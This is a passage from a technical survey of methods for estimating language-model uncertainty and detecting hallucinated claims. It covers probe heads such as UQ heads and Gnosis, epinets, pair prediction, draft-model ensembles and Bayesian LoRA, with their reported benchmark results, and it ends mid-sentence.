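The head may also learn which questions are hard for all models rather than which ones its own model can answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same architecture but different training text. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only B answered correctly. B's averages were 0.477 on its own successes and 0.409 on A's. Each head therefore had some information about its own model, but the difference was only about 6 points. The researchers also trained heads to predict one model's successes, starting from either model's weights. For B's successes, starting from B gave a better AUROC than starting from A (0.872 against 0.846), but for A's the starting point made no difference (0.863 both times). Much of what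 the heads learned was probably how difficult questions are in general.

Unlike the value head, the heads described below are added to a frozen language model, so they cannot change its answers. They also use the answer as well as the question, which should help for the same reason that an "I don't know" token works better after an answer than before it. Estimates from the question alone are still useful because they take less computation than writing an answer first. The yes-or-no method of Chen and colleagues is a recent example that needs no training.

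### Heads that read attention and token probabilities

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single score for the whole answer is of limited use. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes uncertainty quantification (UQ) heads that score each claim separately. In a biography of a singer, the head might flag "20 Grammy Awards" but not the rest of the sentence. A separate model first splits the text into claims and records which tokens belong to each.

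The UQ head uses two kinds of input for every token. The first is the attention weights from that token to the few tokens just before it, taken from the attention heads in the language model's layers. (Attention heads are part of the original model, unlike the UQ head.) Using the previous two tokens worked best for both models in the main tests. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so this gives up to 2,048 weights per token. The second is the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

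A small network compresses these numbers into a shorter vector and adds a learned marker to show whether the token belongs to the claim being examined. A transformer with one or two layers then processes the vectors of all the tokens together. The head averages the transformer's outputs over the tokens of the claim, and a classifier turns the average into a score between 0 and 1. The module has about 10 million parameters and adds about 5% to the running time, not counting the time spent extracting claims.

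Training the head requires many examples of true and false claims. Shelmanov and colleagues asked each language model to write about fairly well-known people, so that it would make some mistakes but not too many. GPT-4o divided the answers into claims, reasoned about each one at length, and then labelled it supported, unsupported or unknown. For Mistral this produced 57,671 claims from 3,300 biographies, and labelling the biographies of one model cost around $100. All the false claims were mistakes the model had made itself, whereas earlier researchers had often written false statements by hand, which may not resemble a model's own mistakes.

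The researchers tested the head on biographies and on seven subjects it had not seen in training. They measured its performance by PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging a claim varies. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that the head flags. Random scoring gets a PR-AUC equal to the proportion of claims that are unsupported. That proportion is 12% for landmarks and 29% for biographies, so a PR-AUC of 0.34 is respectable for landmarks but would be poor for biographies.

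| Subject (Mistral 7B) | Random score | Claim Conditioned Probability | SAPLMA | Factoscope | Lookback Lens | UQ head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
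| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Claim Conditioned Probability is a score computed from token probabilities, and it did best among the methods that need no labels. The next three, SAPLMA, Factoscope and Lookback Lens, are trained detectors. SAPLMA feeds hidden states to a small network, while Factoscope combines hidden states with information on how the ranking of candidate tokens changes from layer to layer. Lookback Lens feeds a linear classifier only the balance between attention to the prompt and attention to the text already written. The UQ head scored highest on everything except landmarks, where SAPLMA was ahead by 0.01.

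The researchers also trained heads for Gemma 2 9B on English biographies and tried them on biographies in other languages.

| Language (Gemma 2 9B) | Random score | Claim Conditioned Probability | SAPLMA | Factoscope | Lookback Lens | UQ head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Russian | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
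| German | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The head beat the untrained scores in all three new languages by 9 to 13 points, although in Russian it only tied with Lookback Lens. These are large improvements on weak baselines, and a PR-AUC near 0.5 still leaves a user with many false alarms or many missed errors. GPT-4o also labelled the test claims, so the figures measure how well each method predicts GPT-4o's verdicts. If GPT-4o tends to reject true but obscure claims, a trained head can learn to reject them too, which would raise its score.

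### Gnosis

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes Gnosis, a head that uses both hidden states and attention to give one score to a whole answer. Its main technical problem is the size of the attention maps. A full map records the weight between every pair of tokens, and a reasoning model may write 12,000 tokens before it answers, which makes 144 million entries for a single attention head.

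Gnosis takes the final-layer hidden state of every token in the prompt and the answer, and resamples this sequence to a fixed length of 192 positions. Convolutions (filters that combine neighbouring positions) then pick up local patterns, and an attention-based step summarises the result in one vector, the hidden-state descriptor.

A parallel branch processes the attention maps. Gnosis takes the maps from one layer in every five, shrinks each to a 256 by 256 grid, and describes the grid using a small image-recognition network and fixed statistics, such as how widely the attention spreads and how much of it stays on nearby tokens. Further layers combine these descriptions across the model's attention heads and layers into an attention descriptor. A small network then joins this descriptor with the one from the other branch and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. The added parts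 have about 5 million parameters in total.

The training data were about 14,000 competition mathematics problems, with two solutions each, and 40,000 TriviaQA questions with one answer each. A program labeled the responses by comparing them with reference answers, so no person or judge model was needed. For the largest model, gpt-oss-20B, generating the data and training the head took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost about $25.

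TriviaQA is the benchmark that most directly tests stored facts. Ghasemabadi and Niu report the following AUROC values on 18,000 questions held out of training.

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B Thinking | Qwen3 4B Instruct | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
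| Gnosis | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

A reward model is a separate language model trained to score answers, and this one is over a thousand times the size of Gnosis. On the mathematics competitions, Gnosis scored 0.93 to 0.96 on answers from the Qwen models and 0.85 on answers from gpt-oss-20B. On MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions from 14 fields that Gnosis had not trained on, it scored 0.74 to 0.82. But when gpt-oss-20B wrote the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Gnosis on both mathematics (0.92) and MMLU-Pro (0.78).

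With Qwen3 1.7B, a simpler trained probe that uses only the hidden state at the final answer token scored lower than Gnosis: 0.86 versus 0.95 on mathematics, 0.71 versus 0.87 on TriviaQA, and 0.69 versus 0.80 on MMLU-Pro. This suggests that evidence of an error is spread across the answer.

On mathematics and trivia, Gnosis also came close to its final accuracy once the model had generated 40% of its answer, although Gnosis had trained only on complete answers. A system could use these early predictions to stop a failing attempt and pass the question to a larger model. But Gnosis also processes the prompt, so part of its early success may come from detecting hard questions rather than mistakes in the answer.

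Models in the same family can also share a head. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained one on Qwen3 1.7B and used it to score answers from larger Qwen3 models. For the 4B Thinking model, it reached 0.93 on mathematics, compared with 0.96 for a head trained on the 4B model itself. The figures were 0.86 and 0.89 on TriviaQA, and 0.81 and 0.82 on MMLU-Pro. Sharing works less well between models that write differently, such as one that reasons at length and one that answers directly.

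### Attention or hidden states

The two designs give the head different inputs. Artem Shelmanov argues in *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), an article from his university, MBZUAI, that a detector based on hidden states tends to memorize which topics the language model handles well instead of learning a general notion of confidence. A hidden state represents what a text is about, so a head could learn that the model often errs on minor athletes and flag every claim about one. That would help with biographies of athletes but not with text about landmarks. He calls the preference for attention an intuition, and the results partly support it.

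The most direct evidence is an ablation by Shelmanov and colleagues, who trained the same small transformer on different inputs. Attention and token probabilities together gave a PR-AUC of 0.642, while hidden states alone gave 0.582. Adding hidden states to attention and token probabilities lowered the score to 0.589. Heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while some attention-based heads had not overfit after ten. The ablation shows that hidden states make it easier to overfit to 3,300 texts, but because the test texts were also biographies, it doesn't show whether the heads had memorized topics.

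The subject-by-subject results come closer to testing that. If hidden-state detectors memorize topics, they should fall further behind the UQ head on new subjects. Factoscope, which the researchers rebuilt with the same kind of transformer as the UQ head, trailed it by 5 points on biographies and by an average of about 8 on the seven other subjects. SAPLMA's gap shrank instead, from 12 points on biographies to about 9 elsewhere. These gaps are only roughly comparable, since the share of false claims differs between subjects. Both detectors still beat the best untrained score on most new subjects, which they could hardly have done by memorizing facts about biographies. The results across languages support Shelmanov better. In Chinese, both hidden-state detectors fell below the untrained score, while the two attention-based detectors stayed above it. In German, though, Lookback Lens had almost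 no advantage over the hidden-state detectors.

The ablation of Gnosis, on Qwen3 1.7B, gives a different picture.

| Input to Gnosis (AUROC) | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Attention only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

For short factual answers, hidden states did 9 points better than attention, and adding attention to them didn't help. However, these answers came from TriviaQA, which was in the training mix, so memorized topics would help most here. On MMLU-Pro, which was not in the mix, attention did better, as Shelmanov would predict. But the lead is only 2 points and could have another cause. Ghasemabadi and Niu think attention helps more with long reasoning, and MMLU-Pro questions need more of it than trivia questions do.

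The two groups also mean different things by "attention". The UQ head receives the exact weights between neighbouring tokens, together with token probabilities. The published ablation includes a head that scored 0.609 using only the attention ratios of Lookback Lens, but none that uses the exact weights without the probabilities. Gnosis receives shrunken maps, and for an answer of 12,000 tokens each cell covers about 47 tokens in each direction, which blurs the weights between neighbours. Its hidden-state branch uses the final layer, from which the model computes its token probabilities, so the poor result for attention alone on TriviaQA may partly reflect missing probabilities. The training sets differ as well. A head trained on 40,000 questions about many subjects has less opportunity to overfit to a few topics than one trained on 3,300 biographies.

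There is independent reason to think that weights between neighbouring tokens contain a signal. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, a group that includes Shelmanov, asked Llama-3.1 8B what King Henry holds in a portrait of Henry VIII. The model said a falcon, and the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. One attention head in layer 29 gave fairly high weight to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. The researchers turned this pattern into a score that needs no labels and no added module. In each layer they pick the attention head with the highest average weight on the preceding token, and compute

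confidence at token i = α × p + (1 − α) × a × confidence at token i − 1

where p is the probability of the token, a is its attention to the previous one, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5, p is 0.8 and the previous confidence is 0.8. With a at 0.6, the new confidence is 0.64, and if a drops to 0.1 it is 0.44, although the token is just as probable. A score like this cannot memorize topics from labelled examples, because it has none.

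Vazhentsev and colleagues also write that trained detectors often fail to generalize, citing Lookback Lens and another attention-based detector among their examples. This suggests that the problem lies in supervised training, whatever the input. On the present evidence, attention with token probabilities is the safer choice when the training data cover a single subject. With broader data, hidden states are worth including and may be the better source for short facts. A fairer test would be to train both kinds of head on the same texts, with the same network, and compare them on new subjects. In a mixture-of-experts model, disagreement between the experts could also be an input.

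### Reuse in a Persian medical model

Another group, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026), tested the UQ head in *Gaokerena*. They built two Persian medical models on Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, and wanted a warning signal for unreliable claims. Repeated sampling had proved a coarse guide. Another model, Med-Gemma, took a 168-question medical exam five times and never changed an answer, yet only 37.5% of its answers were correct.

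The group could not use an already trained head, because a head learns the internal signals of one particular model. Translating the English training data was also unsatisfactory because each translated claim had to be matched again to the right tokens. The researchers instead had both models answer 1,600 medical questions in Persian and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to check the more than 54,000 claims from each model. The head kept the original design, whose inputs are the attention to the three preceding tokens and the four highest token probabilities.

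On held-out answers, the two heads reached AUROCs of 0.785 and 0.781. The first had a PR-AUC of 0.482 on a test set where 21% of the claims were false. At its default threshold, it flagged about 530 of 1,951 claims. About 240 of those were false, and it missed about 170 other false claims. So the method works with another language, subject and base model when someone prepares new labels, but the evidence is thin. Each test set came from only 50 answers, and Ghassabi and colleagues did not compare the heads with any other detector, so we can't tell whether token probabilities alone would have done as well. They consider the models unfit for clinical use at their current performance.

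### Predicting errors and locating missing knowledge

All of these heads learn to predict whether an answer or claim will count as correct, but an answer can be wrong for reasons other than a missing fact. A model may have all the facts a mathematics problem requires and still make a multiplication error. Gnosis did best on mathematics for all the Qwen models, which suggests that it detects failed reasoning at least as well as it detects missing facts. Someone who used its score to decide when to search for a document would sometimes search for facts the model already had.

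The labels add errors of their own. Kadavath and colleagues judged trivia answers by comparing strings of text, which can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Judge models also make mistakes. If 270 of 1,000 claims are false and the judge rejects all of them, along with a tenth of the 730 true ones, then 73 of the 343 claims labelled unsupported, about a fifth, are true. Labels can also overstate what a model knows. If a model is asked to name a composite number (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100 and picks at random, it is right about three times in four, so its target P(IK) is about 0.75 even if it doesn't know what "composite" means.

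Some gaps in a model's knowledge may not be detectable from its internal state. Shelmanov and colleagues note that a model trained on misinformation is confident in its false answers, and their heads cannot solve this problem. A head trained on labelled errors could still learn that certain topics are unreliable, but Shelmanov objects to hidden-state detectors doing this.

Whether a fact lies inside the parametric boundary also depends on how the model answers when the question is worded differently. The thirty samples behind P(IK) give a better estimate than the single answer that Gnosis labels for each trivia question, but they still test only one wording. Researchers could find out what the heads detect by asking each question in many wordings and checking whether the score separates facts the model never produces from facts it produces only sometimes. The comparison of models A and B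 comes closest to such a test here, and it showed a small effect. Gnosis also transfers easily between Qwen models, which suggests that it relies largely on signs of error that the models share.

Finally, a head of this kind outputs a single number that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. If a model splits its samples evenly between two dates for a battle, one of them correct, the target for P(IK) is 0.5. The target is also 0.5 when the question is how a fair coin will land.

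## Adding a small network that represents disagreement: the epinet

An epinet is a small network that lets an existing model forecast two outcomes together. Such a joint forecast can show whether the model's uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic, which a forecast of a single outcome cannot.

### Predicting two outcomes together

Suppose a forecaster has a fair coin and a biased coin that lands on one side 80% of the time, but does not know which side the bias favors. For the forecaster, the chance of heads on the first toss is 50% with either coin. To calculate the chance that the biased coin lands heads twice in a row, the forecaster averages over its two possible biases, which gives 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34.

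| Coin | Two heads | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads | Two tails | Chance of heads after one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Unknown bias | 34% | 16% | 16% | 34% | 68% |

The first toss changes the forecast for the next one only if the forecaster learns something about the coin from it. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Epistemic Neural Networks* with a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. A network might give each label 50% because people disagree about the drawing, in which case one person's label doesn't help predict the next person's. But if the network gives 50% because it has seen too few such drawings, the first label makes the second largely predictable.

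An ordinary network can make a joint forecast only by multiplying its separate forecasts, which treats all uncertainty as randomness, as if each outcome were an independent coin flip. Osband and colleagues prove that a network can have nearly optimal single predictions and still, in some decision problems, lead to actions no better than random guessing. Good joint predictions rule this out. An ensemble of separately trained networks can produce them, but each member takes as much compute as the original model.

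### How the epinet works

An epinet imitates a large ensemble with one small network. It takes features from the base model, usually the last hidden state, together with a list of random numbers z called the epistemic index. Its output is added to the base model's scores before softmax:

output(x, z) = base(x) + learnable(features, z) + prior(features, z)

Each draw of z gives a slightly different set of predictions, much like one member of an ensemble. The base model runs once per input, and only the epinet runs again for each draw.

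The prior part is a network with random weights that never change. The learnable part starts with outputs near zero, and training adjusts it so that the sum fits the data for every likely z. Training uses the ordinary loss for single predictions. A stop-gradient treats the features as constants in the epinet's updates, so the epinet's errors do not alter the layers that produced the features. The base model can also stay frozen throughout.

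In a made-up example of how the spread arises, the base model gives *rabbit* and *duck* equal scores for each of two drawings. The training data contain many drawings like the first, labeled *rabbit* and *duck* equally often, but none like the second. For simplicity, z is a single number and the prior part adds 2z to the score for *rabbit*.

| z | Prior part | Learned part, familiar drawing | Chance of rabbit, familiar | Learned part, unfamiliar drawing | Chance of rabbit, unfamiliar |
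|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −3 | +3 | 50% | 0 | 5% |
| −0.5 | −1 | +1 | 50% | 0 | 27% |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 50% | 0 | 73% |
| 1.5 | +3 | −3 | 50% | 0 | 95% |

The average prediction is 50% for both drawings. For the familiar one, the learned part has cancelled the prior, so the variance across draws of z is zero and two labels would match 50% of the time. For the unfamiliar one, the variance is 0.13 and two labels would match 76% of the time. High variance, or high mutual information between the answer and z, indicates ignorance.

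The prior part makes the predictions differ where data are missing. Without it, the draws could all give the same prediction for an unfamiliar drawing, because the learnable part starts near zero for every z and trains on the same labels. With it, the predictions differ by default, and training has to bring them into agreement. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same roles for the two parts in a system that learns to act from recorded data. There, the learnable part shapes the uncertainty in well-explored regions, and the prior guides predictions where data are sparse.

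This design has two weak points. The designer's choice of prior determines how wide the spread is far from the data, so the prior needs tuning. The epinet also relies entirely on the features it receives. If a language model gives an invented building nearly the same hidden state as a real one, the learned part will probably cancel the prior for both, and the spread will vanish for the invented building, where it is needed most.

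Osband and colleagues tested the epinet on synthetic data and images. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they added it to frozen image-recognition networks. The combined model made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of them. Classification accuracy hardly changed. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) reports an independent test of an epinet on a vision transformer, using another image set. The epinet reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for an ensemble of 16 full models and 76.6% for a single model. Its calibration error was 12.8%, worse than the ensemble's 10.0% and slightly better than the single model's 14.5%.

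### Choosing training examples for BERT

The best evidence for epinets on language models comes from work on choosing which examples to train on. Osband, Asghari and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the eight classification tasks of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023). In one task, MNLI, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The epinet took BERT's last hidden layer as input and had two layers of 50 units.

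At each training step, the system took 40 unlabelled examples, drew ten values of z, and requested labels for the four on which the resulting predictions disagreed most. On average, it used about half the labels to match an ordinary BERT trained on the full data. This baseline was hard to beat because the researchers tuned the ordinary BERT separately for each amount of data and picked its best training step in hindsight.

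They also tried choosing examples by the entropy of the averaged prediction, or by the gap between the two most likely labels. These scores do not distinguish ambiguous examples from unfamiliar ones, and on MNLI neither method matched ordinary training on all the data. An epinet did much worse with randomly chosen examples than with examples selected using its own predictions, so the gain came from the choice of examples and not from the extra layers. Ensembles and dropout (which switches off random units to produce varied predictions) also greatly reduced the number of labels needed, but required more computation.

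The experiment shows that the epinet's spread identifies examples from which BERT can learn, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. The researchers did not test whether the spread also identifies wrong answers. BERT also chose among a few fixed labels, which are far easier to model than free text.

### An epinet on Llama-2

Verma, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing LLM Hallucinations Using Epistemic Neural Networks*, attached an epinet to a frozen 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and trained the epinet to predict the next token. They believed they were the first to do this. They combined the epinet with DoLa, a method that subtracts an early layer's token scores from the final layer's to favour factual continuations. The epinet took the hidden states of both layers as input, and they added its output to DoLa's scores.

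The test was TruthfulQA, 817 questions about common misconceptions. In the MC1 version one option is correct, and in MC2 half of them are.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 28.5% | 43.4% |
| With DoLa | 31.2% | 62.1% |
| With DoLa and epinet, 1 pass through the training data | 31.3% | 61.1% |
| With DoLa and epinet, 50 passes | 25.1% | 48.1% |
| With DoLa and epinet, 100 passes | 27.3% | 38.5% |

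After one pass, the epinet made almost no difference. After 100 passes, the combination did worse than plain Llama-2 on both versions. Verma and colleagues plausibly attribute this to overfitting. Their software had to hold all the training data in memory, so they trained the epinet on only about 67,000 tokens from 600 samples of web text. They considered training finished when the loss settled below 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct next token. No language model predicts new web text that well, so an epinet that reached this level had memorized its samples.

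The negative result provides little evidence about whether epinets can detect what a model doesn't know, because Verma and colleagues did not check whether the draws disagreed more on questions the model got wrong. They measured whether adding the epinet improved the answers, but the ImageNet results had already shown that an epinet barely changes single predictions.

Llama-2 was also trained on far more text than the epinet, which learned to cancel its prior from only 600 samples. The epinet's draws may disagree about a fact that Llama-2 learned well, merely because those samples included nothing similar. An epinet meant to show the limits of a language model's knowledge would probably need training text nearly as broad as the model's own.

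Few newer studies seem to have added an epinet to a language model. One is *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025), which again uses BERT and studies how to choose training examples. Other recent work applies epinets outside language. *E-PINNs* (2025) adds one to networks that solve physics equations, and *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) uses one to guide a search. It is still unclear whether an epinet can flag false statements in generated text.

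### Predicting pairs of answers

A model can also learn joint prediction directly from pairs of answers. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) collect two independent answers to each training question and train the model to predict the first, then the second with the first as input. If the model can already predict how people answer the question, seeing the first answer doesn't improve its prediction of the second. The size of any improvement therefore measures how much the model has left to learn about how people answer.

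To score an answer, the system computes two probabilities. The first, p₁, is the answer's probability given the question alone. The other, p₂, is its probability after the model has seen that same answer as the first of the pair. Then

epistemic variance = p₁ × (p₂ − p₁)

confidence = p₁ / p₂

For the fair coin, p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5, so the variance is 0 and the confidence is 1. For the coin of unknown bias, p₂ is 0.68 and the variance is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. This equals 0.3², the squared distance between the forecast of 50% and the true probability of 80% or 20%.

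The confidence score also removes the effect of wording, which was a problem for the "I don't know" token. Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer to make true statements about the digits of π, then asked it about the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned.

| Answer | Probability at first | After seeing the same answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.09 |
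| "Sure, that's six" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.25 |
| "That is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.28 |
| "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |

All the probabilities are low because a digit can be described in many ways. The ratio cancels this out and leaves roughly the chance that the statement is true. Of the ten digits, five are even and three have five-letter names.

For example, a model might be unable to tell ten questions apart, with a certain sentence true for only one of them. If people give that sentence 2% of the time for that question and never for the other nine, p₁ is the average, 0.2%. Once the model has the sentence as input, it can rule out the other nine questions, so p₂ is 2%. The ratio p₁/p₂ is 0.1, the share of the questions for which the sentence is true. If the sentence were true for several questions and people used it at different rates on them, the ratio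 would be lower than that share, making it a cautious estimate.

This leads to a guaranteed limit on how often a system hallucinates. Johnson and colleagues call an answer a statistical hallucination if the process that produced the training answers would never give it. They prove that the share of such answers is at most one minus the average confidence of the answers given. A system that answers only when its confidence is at least 0.95 would therefore hallucinate in at most 5% of its answers.

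The proof makes no assumption about how the true answers vary, but it needs other conditions:

- The model must be calibrated on pairs. Among questions that it treats alike, each pair of answers must occur as often as it predicts.
- The two training answers must be independent. If one person copied from the other, peeking would help even a model that knew the subject.
- The choice of answer may depend on the question only through the model's predictions.
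- The bound is an average over questions like those in training, and does not hold for each question separately.

If the people who supply the answers share a misconception, a model that repeats it with full confidence does not count as hallucinating, because their answers are the standard.

For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues relax the first condition by using a held-out set of paired answers to correct the error estimates of a badly calibrated model.

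They tested the variance estimate on CIFAR-10H, a set of images each labeled by at least 50 people, so the true split of opinion is approximately known. In a harder version, they scrambled the middle of each image and added extra classes. A good estimate should equal the actual squared error.

| Method | Estimated / actual error | Estimated / actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 / 0.053 | 0.014 / 0.148 |
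| Epinet | 0.015 / 0.071 | 0.087 / 0.163 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 / 0.068 | 0.134 / 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, network designed for uncertainty | 0.054 / 0.052 | 0.153 / 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its estimate of that error did not change because its members had all failed in the same way and their predictions still agreed. The epinet's estimate rose with the difficulty but was still only about half of its actual error. Pair prediction came much closer because the second label provides direct evidence of what the network has missed.

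In the π experiment, the researchers used a transformer with 19 million parameters and drew 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually slightly below the bound. Filtering by confidence also allowed more answers, with a smaller share of false ones, than filtering by probability or by grouping answers with the same meaning. But some scores exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and malformed sentences occasionally scored 10,000 or more. The researchers therefore rejected answers whose confidence was far above or below 1.

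Pair prediction requires little change to the architecture. The image networks need an output for every pair of labels, while a language model needs only training data in a different format. That data is harder to obtain, because ordinary text rarely contains two independent answers to the same question. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs for fine-tuning, but their tests used small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks. The guarantee depends on how well the model is calibrated on pairs, and this is unknown for large pretrained models giving long answers.

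### Small models as stand-ins for a large one

Another way to avoid a large ensemble is to build one from small models. Some systems already use a small draft model to propose tokens that a large target model then checks, because this speeds up generation. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, train several drafts on different parts of the target's own answers and estimate the target's epistemic uncertainty at each token as

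uncertainty = disagreement among the drafts + distance of their average from the target

The disagreement term is the mutual information from the entropy formula, computed across the drafts instead of across different weights for the target. The distance term accounts for the drafts' imperfect imitation of the target.

The target was Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the only dataset was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Since nobody can observe the target's true epistemic uncertainty, the researchers simulated it by adding random noise to the target's weights and measuring how much the noisy copies disagreed. Training six 3-billion-parameter drafts on separate data cut the error of the estimate from 0.327 to 0.204. The drafts can therefore reproduce the effect of that noise, but this effect may differ from that of real ignorance.

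Training the drafts made almost no difference to how well they detected wrong answers (AUROC was 0.785 without training and 0.784 with it), but the trained drafts were better calibrated. TokUR, which runs the target model several times with perturbed weights, scored 0.782. The methods differed more in how much computation they required, which Park and colleagues estimate by adding up the parameters of every model that has to run.

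| Method | Parameters run | Cost relative to the target alone | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokUR, three runs of the target | 24 billion | 3.00 | 0.782 |
| Target and six 3-billion drafts | 26 billion | 3.25 | 0.784 |
| Target and six 1-billion drafts | 14 billion | 1.75 | 0.778 |

Park and colleagues describe the extra overhead as negligible because draft models are often in memory already. That holds only for a system that already runs all six, but one is enough to speed up generation. By their own count, the larger draft models add more overhead than TokUR.

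An epinet would need less computation than the draft models. The one that Verma and colleagues put on Llama-2 had about 22 million parameters, and each draw would also have to pass through the model's output layer, which has about 131 million. Ten draws would add about 1.5 billion parameters' worth of computation, between a fifth and a quarter of the amount needed to run Llama-2 once. Six 1-billion-parameter drafts add 75% to the computation of their target model, and they also need separate training and storage. However, the drafts have passed a test of error detection on generated text, which the epinet has not, and Park and colleagues did not compare the two.

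The drafts could also do badly on rare facts, which GSM8K hardly tests. A small model stores fewer facts than a large one. If the target has stored an obscure date and none of the drafts have, the drafts' guesses will differ from one another and their average will be far from the target's answer. Both terms of the formula will then be large, and the method will wrongly indicate that the target lacks the fact.

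## Treating adapter weights and expert routing as uncertain

An epinet produces varied predictions with the help of an added network. A model can also produce them from its own parts, if researchers replace some of its fixed numbers with probability distributions. The system draws a value for each of these numbers, runs the model, and repeats this several times. With N draws of the weights W, the prediction for a question x is the average

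p(y | x) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ p(y | x, Wₙ)

Disagreement between the draws, measured as mutual information, indicates ignorance.

The distribution should favour weights that fit the training data well. Statisticians call it the posterior, and it is infeasible to compute for a whole language model. A Gaussian over 7 billion weights needs a table of how each weight varies with every other, which has 49 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore keep most of the model fixed and treat only a small part as uncertain, such as a fine-tuning adapter or the router of a mixture of experts.

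### A Gaussian around a fine-tuned adapter

LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 8, W₀ contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain about 65,500.

Laplace-LoRA, which Adam Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, begins after ordinary fine-tuning has found the best adapter weights, θ*. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves away from its best value, the data determine that weight closely. If the loss hardly changes, many values would have done as well. The Laplace approximation turns this curvature into a Gaussian, which *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such methods, gives as

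θ ~ Normal(θ*, Σ), with Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

F is the curvature measured on the fine-tuning data, I is the identity matrix, and λ expresses a prior assumption that adapter weights are close to zero. With λ = 1, a weight with a curvature of 99 has a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while a weight with no curvature keeps a standard deviation of 1.

The method then treats the model's scores as a linear function of the adapter weights near θ*. The scores therefore also follow a Gaussian, with covariance JΣJᵀ, where J is the matrix of how strongly each score responds to each weight. Suppose the leading answer is 2 points ahead of its only rival, which gives it a probability of 88%. If that lead changes by 2 points for every unit of the well-determined weight, its standard deviation is 0.2 and most draws give a probability between 86% and 90%. If the lead changes at the same rate with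 the undetermined weight instead, its standard deviation is 2 and most draws give between 50% and 98%.

### BLoB and C-LoRA

Laplace-LoRA estimates the spread only after training has fixed the centre. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, argue that this split leads to poor estimates, and learn both at once. In their method the weights are

W = W₀ + B(M + Ω ∘ ε)

M holds the mean of each entry of A, Ω holds its standard deviation, ε is fresh random noise, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. B starts at zero, so that the adapter changes nothing at first, and it stays an ordinary matrix because noise in both matrices would make early training very unstable. Treating only A as uncertain also halves the extra memory.

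The loss has two parts. The first is the usual one, computed with randomly drawn weights. The second is a penalty that, apart from a constant, equals

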